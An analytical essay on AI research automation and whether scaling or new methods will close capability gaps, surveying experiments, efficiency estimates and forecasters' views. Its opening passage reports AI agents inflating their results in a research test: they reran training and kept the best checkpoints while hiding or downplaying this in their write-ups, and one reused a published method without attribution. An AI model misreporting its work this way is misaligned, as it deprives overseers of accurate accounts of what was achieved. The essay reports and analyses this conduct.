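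Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) was the method to match. After a failed attempt, the model being trained re-evaluates that attempt using feedback, such as an error message, and learns from the difference. This provides much more information from a failure than a single score of zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, judged generously. The method also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, its share fell to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

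Both models then wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. They had rerun nearly identical training several times and used the best results. If repeated runs of one method typically vary by 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average, so a useless method looks like progress. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. A supervisor would have had to repeat much of the analysis to find out that little had worked.

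Newer models did better, but they had a major advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, and the change it presented as its main novelty contributed little. No model matched the original result, even when Epoch AI supplied the paper. So the agents had trouble both finding a difficult idea and implementing it.

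The experiment is strong evidence that these models couldn't reliably produce an advance of this size on demand. It is weaker evidence that they are worse than human researchers, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Many capable teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have found nothing as good. A fairer comparison would give several teams the same baseline and budget and count their failures too. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score here. Kirgis and colleagues left the model out of their study for that reason.

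The Kirgis study, from July 2026, gave AI agents more freedom. The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model's own use and separate funds for GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

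Both agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks, although nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

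The difficulties began when the first ideas failed. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after 5 hours. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests, then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. Each had more than half of its model budget left at the end, so both could have started again. Instead, one reviewer said, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

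The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and never rethought the project. One possible remedy is to use AI reviews as a score in RL. But since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad or simply reject everything. They would have to be tested on good papers as well, and human judgements of quality are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed so often that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been judged again.

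Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced similar failures, so the choice of model and software probably wasn't the main cause. That run used up its model budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time left.

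Sol behaved honestly in that project, registering its hypotheses in advance and reporting a negative result. In Epoch AI's test the same model inflated its score, which suggests that its honesty depends heavily on the setting. Epoch AI gave it a score to beat, and it could raise its own score through reruns, whereas reruns could do little for a paper that needed a convincing idea. Removing numerical targets would reduce the incentive to cheat, but it would also reduce the feedback from which agents learn best.

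The Decoder reports a more favourable figure from Anthropic, which says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. This figure and the Kirgis findings could both be true. If an agent makes 95 choices about how to run a project and a person makes 5, including what to study and when to abandon it, the person may still determine most of the project's value. The percentage would be more informative if Anthropic weighted decisions by their consequences.

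Success in mathematics doesn't show how soon models will make those five decisions well. People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before, and Lean could check a proof of it. A model working on such a problem can try an enormous number of lemmas and keep those that help, wasting only computing power on the rest. Choosing useful lemmas does take judgement, and the proof shows that a model and a mathematician can exercise it together. But every choice served a goal that was already fixed, and each completed step was definitively judged correct or incorrect.

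Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no similar check exists for whether a new research question is worthwhile. A question can be precise and answerable but worthless, and its value may depend on what other people do with the answer years later. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a similar problem throughout science and calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Even a correct proof can leave mathematicians without an explanation of why it works, which they need to decide what to ask next. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

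Some parts of research judgement can be turned into checkable tasks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a model on pairs of published ideas to predict which would perform better in experiments. It was right 64% of the time on a set of language-processing ideas, compared with 49% for human experts, who did no better than chance. An agent with this skill could waste fewer experiments, and labs have large private records of failed ideas they could use to train it. But the training data only recorded which idea scored higher on a chosen benchmark, so it gave the model no information about whether that benchmark was worth improving.

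## Whether scaling or new methods will close the gaps

Labs can try to fix these weaknesses by using more computing power or by inventing new methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this choice as arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It distinguishes whether scaling will keep producing gains from whether those gains will ever be enough. OpenAI's falling loss is good evidence that the gains are continuing, but much weaker evidence that a larger model of the same kind would learn a job the way an employee does.

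Scaling and new methods can also work together. OpenAI used a new method when it trained o1 to reason at length, then scaled that method by giving o3 more than ten times as much reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis which found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. In 2023, it would have been right to predict both that bigger base models wouldn't be enough and that more compute would keep improving results.

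Even ordinary scaling needs repeated gains in efficiency. With the round exponents used earlier, halving the gap between a model's loss and its floor takes 64 times the compute. If a lab can afford four times as many chips, the other factor of 16, or four doublings of efficiency, has to come from faster chips, less precise arithmetic or software that wastes less of the hardware's capacity. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that scaling curves hide the need for these gains because they relate loss to the number of calculations, not to what the calculations cost.

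### How much comes from compute

Researchers can estimate the computing power used in a training run, but they can't observe better methods directly, so they usually count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. That includes gains from better networks, but also from cleaner text, synthetic data and careful tuning. It can also include gains from another model's compute. DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

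Estimates of the total vary widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each level with the least compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

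The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute". Compute's share of that growth is the logarithm of the growth in compute divided by the logarithm of the growth in effective compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of the growth |
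|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 59% |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | 54% |
| Epoch AI's guess, 2026 | 10 times | 41% |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 37% to 28% |

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a much larger share. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and attributed 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold, which added 2.9 to the log-odds, while methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold, which added 0.7. A model that started at 20% would reach about 82% with the extra compute alone, but only 33% with the shared methods alone.

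However, the study's comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That starting point is too low, because GPT-4 was already available when Llama 2 came out and was much stronger. OpenAI had also released o1 before GPT-4.5, and o1 scored higher on Epoch AI's index. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the growth in compute and misses the most important new method of the period. The study also found that methods mattered a great deal below the frontier. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did.

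Dividing progress into shares also assumes that compute and methods work separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which they don't. If $T$ is training compute and $A$ the quality of the methods, capability is

$$C = T\times\min(A,T)$$

so better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose $A$ and $T$ are both 10, which makes $C$ 100. Doubling $A$ alone changes nothing, doubling $T$ alone gives 200, and doubling both gives 400. There is no single correct way to divide that fourfold gain between the two.

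Real progress seems to have come partly from changes that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms) to two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. But they trained networks with at most $10^{18}$ calculations and extrapolated to $10^{23}$.

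Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the problem is small over a single year. In his invented example, a lab trains a 2026 model with $3\times10^{25}$ calculations, and the previous year's methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. At the previous year's scale of $10^{25}$, the new methods would still improve efficiency 2.5-fold. Labs could settle the matter by publishing both figures, since the smaller test takes little compute.

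For now, compute and methods (including data) each seem to account for much of the progress, and nobody can confidently say which contributes more.

### Scale, perhaps with a discovery or two

Amodei has believed since 2017 that a few factors matter most, including compute, plenty of good data, long training and an objective that keeps working as models grow. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one to three.

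The best argument for his view is that weaknesses that looked fundamental have shrunk without any publicly known new principle. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in six months, and some models began to learn from practice without changes to their weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly thinks the remaining gaps are mainly specialist know-how, data pipelines and experiments, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

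Critics reply that scaling RL takes an enormous amount of compute. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL compute. Since GPT-5, the best ECI score has risen by about 24 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. No lab had a million times more compute, so either Ord's estimate was far too pessimistic or much of the gain came from better base models, methods and training tasks. If better methods were responsible, the gain is only weak evidence that scaling alone is enough.

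Amodei's list of ingredients is also broad enough to include RL, as another objective that scales, and perhaps a future method for continual learning. That breadth makes his position more likely to be right but less useful for predicting what labs will have to invent.

Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He has since shortened his forecast of when it will arrive. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he expected it in three to five years, and in October he expected it in two to three. Between June and October, the latest year in his range moved from 2031 to 2029.

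Demis Hassabis still seems to think something is missing. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has several technical limits to overcome. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* mentions an "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has proposed. A system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Today's models have proved famous conjectures, but this test would also require them to find the right question.

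His position fits the evidence on continual learning fairly well, since notes have helped over short periods and nobody has shown that they can replace years of experience. His estimate of the number of breakthroughs is weaker. Patel argued in his December 2025 essay that continual learning would arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 made in-context learning famous in 2020, and labs have been improving it ever since. If the missing abilities arrive the same way, there may be no distinct breakthroughs to count.

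In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) treats scaling, new paradigms, better coordination between agents and self-improvement as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence. Progress on one route can help the others.

### A return to research

Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to research, this time with very large computers. He said scaling had appealed to companies because it was a fairly safe way to turn money into better models. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, because he thinks they generalise much worse than people. He expected systems that learn like people in 5 to 20 years.

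OpenAI's history up to 2025 supports Sutskever. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher on ECI. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. But after he spoke, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model has reached a loss of 0.732. Sutskever may still be right that this won't produce human-like learning, but scaling could still improve models more than his summary suggested.

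In an interview summarised by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI who helped develop its reasoning models, says that the transformer itself is now the bottleneck. He thinks it has lasted because alternatives took so much work to test. Researchers had to write difficult code for a new design, get it working on a small scale, and then persuade managers to give them the people and chips for a large run. His company, Core Automation, uses coding agents to make such attempts quicker and easier, and hopes to find a network that learns from its users while it works.

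Tworek also says that a new company that copied the large labs' transformers would be bound to lose, so he has a commercial reason to hope for a new design. Small experiments could also miss designs whose advantages, like the transformer's, grow with scale.

### A different foundation

Yann LeCun doubts that language models are the right starting point. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. While still at Meta, he had told AFP that making language models bigger would not by itself produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

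His reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, while predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. An encoder $E$ turns the present scene $x$ and the later scene $y$ into lists of numbers, and a predictor $P$ tries to get from one list to the other. Training reduces

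$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y)\rVert^2$$

so the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same list, which would make the error zero, so the training method has to prevent that. To plan, the system imagines the results of several possible actions and chooses the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta published in 2025, shows why this approach is attractive for robots. After training on more than a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a job requires much more than moving a cup. No world model has come close to language models in programming or mathematics, and frontier models now learn from images as well as text.

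Sutton objects that language models rely too heavily on what people have written, and he thinks systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. Advocates of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models, though. The essay argues that methods making good use of more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

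Sutton's view has a good precedent. AlphaGo began by studying human games of Go, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it without seeing any. But every game of Go ends with a clear result, whereas a network with random weights would almost never write a working program or a valid proof, so RL needs a network that has already been trained on text. Applying RL to such a network is already a limited form of what Sutton recommends, and training on synthetic data that has passed a proof checker or a program's tests doesn't look like a mistake.

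One form of their objection remains open. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a research agenda, asks whether pretraining on human data limits models to human concepts. The recent proofs don't settle the question, because they solved problems that people had already formulated.

### Rapid progress in the same kind of model

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. He expects AI to automate much pretraining research in two to three years, at least on network design and data selection for current kinds of model. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

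He argues that agents can see at once whether a change makes training process more tokens per second or makes an answer cheaper to produce, so they can keep improving these numbers until the chips are close to their physical limits. They have no such number for judging a new idea about how models should learn. As carrying out ideas gets easier, he expects good ideas to become more valuable, which is why he thinks Sutskever announced the age of research a little early.

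The evidence so far fits his view well. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and code, and agents have done competent engineering on research projects whose direction they chose badly. But he also says that many of the RL environments labs buy are poor and that this is clearly fixable, which counts against his view. If poor environments partly explain why models lag outside mathematics and code, fixing them should extend the gains to other work. Better engineering can also make models more capable by making computation cheaper, which would let labs train larger models on the same budget.

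### Leaving the search to AI

Pachocki suggests that AI systems could help find the missing methods. He says an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come in 2027, and compares it to the recent run of results in mathematics. On his measure, the unreleased model is at 0.732, which is 0.032 above the range where he expects new abilities. OpenAI would cover that distance in about two and a half months at its 2026 pace, or in six to seven months at its average pace since GPT-3.5.

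Patel has changed his mind. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. AI's progress on checkable problems helped persuade him.

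A reader had already answered his earlier objection by arguing that the agents can help find out how children learn without learning that way themselves, because they only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is ten years away at the old pace, it would take five years at double the pace and two at five times the pace. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is closer to double than fivefold.

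Pretraining suits this approach unusually well because agents can measure whether a new method lowers the loss on unseen text for a given amount of compute. This test gives them something like the proof checker they have in mathematics. Continual learning and research judgement have no equally good measure, so even many advances in pretraining might do little to improve them. Another reason for doubt is that agents in Epoch AI's experiment failed to match a recent training method developed by humans. Coordination could also limit progress. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers would depend on ways to divide up their work and combine the results.

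### What would count against each view

Few of these people have given a date for each weakness. Where they haven't, the table uses their general forecasts.

| Weakness | Who | What they expect, and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lasting learning after training | Amodei | Context and broad training may be enough, by about 2029 | Agents still stop improving after a few weeks in a job |
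| | Hassabis | Possibly a new discovery, by 2028 or 2029 | Models with fixed weights keep learning a job for many months |
| | Sutton | A system that learns from experience; no date | A language model absorbs months of corrections without forgetting |
| Need for data and weak generalisation | Sutskever | A new way of learning, between 2030 and 2045 | Present methods bring models' need for data close to people's |
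| | LeCun | World models; no date | Language models run robots in unfamiliar homes with little robot data |
| Errors on work that no program can check | Amodei | More training on more varied tasks, by about 2029 | Reliability stalls while RL compute keeps growing |
| | Lambert | Slower gains than in mathematics and code; no date | Better RL environments bring equally fast gains in law or management |
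| Poor judgement in research | Pachocki | AI contributes to fundamental advances, perhaps from 2027 | Agents still can't match unseen human methods in 2028 |
| | Lambert | Excellent engineering in a few years, with people still supplying key ideas | An AI invents something as important as reasoning models |

Several of these views could be right at once. For example, scaling might fix reliability, while continual learning might require a discovery that AI agents help to make.

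### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on this question, with answers from 475 researchers. It is already out of date, because they answered before reasoning models had shown most of what they could do. TechSpot reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, more than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need a substantial symbolic component, meaning software that works with explicit rules and logic. Nobody can now test the prediction about scaling, because the labs changed their approach as well as their scale.

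The closest follow-up survey in 2026 covered when AGI would arrive, but not which methods would produce it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) between 20 April and 11 May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100 moves the experts' median to roughly 2057.

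That is decades later than Hassabis's forecast, partly because the panel's definition is demanding. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A model could transform programming and science without meeting this definition.

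The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in little more than a year.

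Another group did better in a contest described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median forecasts of its more than 400 entrants for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on the labs' revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, but entrants who expected it by then were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Evidently, forecasters can disagree about whether present methods lead to general intelligence and still predict next year's scores about equally well.

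### Earlier predictions of a limit

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models could never learn some facts, such as that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. An unstated fact still affects what people write about spilled drinks and moving furniture, and a model can learn it from that writing.

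Two months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong as a forecast of progress, but Marcus correctly warned that larger networks would remain unreliable and keep making things up. He proposed combining networks with symbolic software, which has partly happened. Models now write and run programs, and Lean, which is symbolic software, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the models learned to use these tools, whereas Marcus wanted engineers to build symbols into the system.

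Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that labs could run out of high-quality text by 2026, assuming they kept using text in the same way. Two years later it moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training data and models could benefit from training on the same text several times.

Sutskever's 2024 claim that pretraining had plateaued was more accurate. It matched OpenAI's published losses fairly well for another year. He did not predict that AI as a whole would stall. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* quotes him as saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

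Sceptics whose predictions failed had mostly assumed that methods would stay the same, or had picked a task that models could learn from text. Warnings about reliability have lasted longer, but they are harder to refute because few sceptics said what error rate would change their minds.

Marcus did make one set of testable predictions. In 2022 he offered to bet that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. The proof task now looks within reach, but the kitchen task looks much harder.
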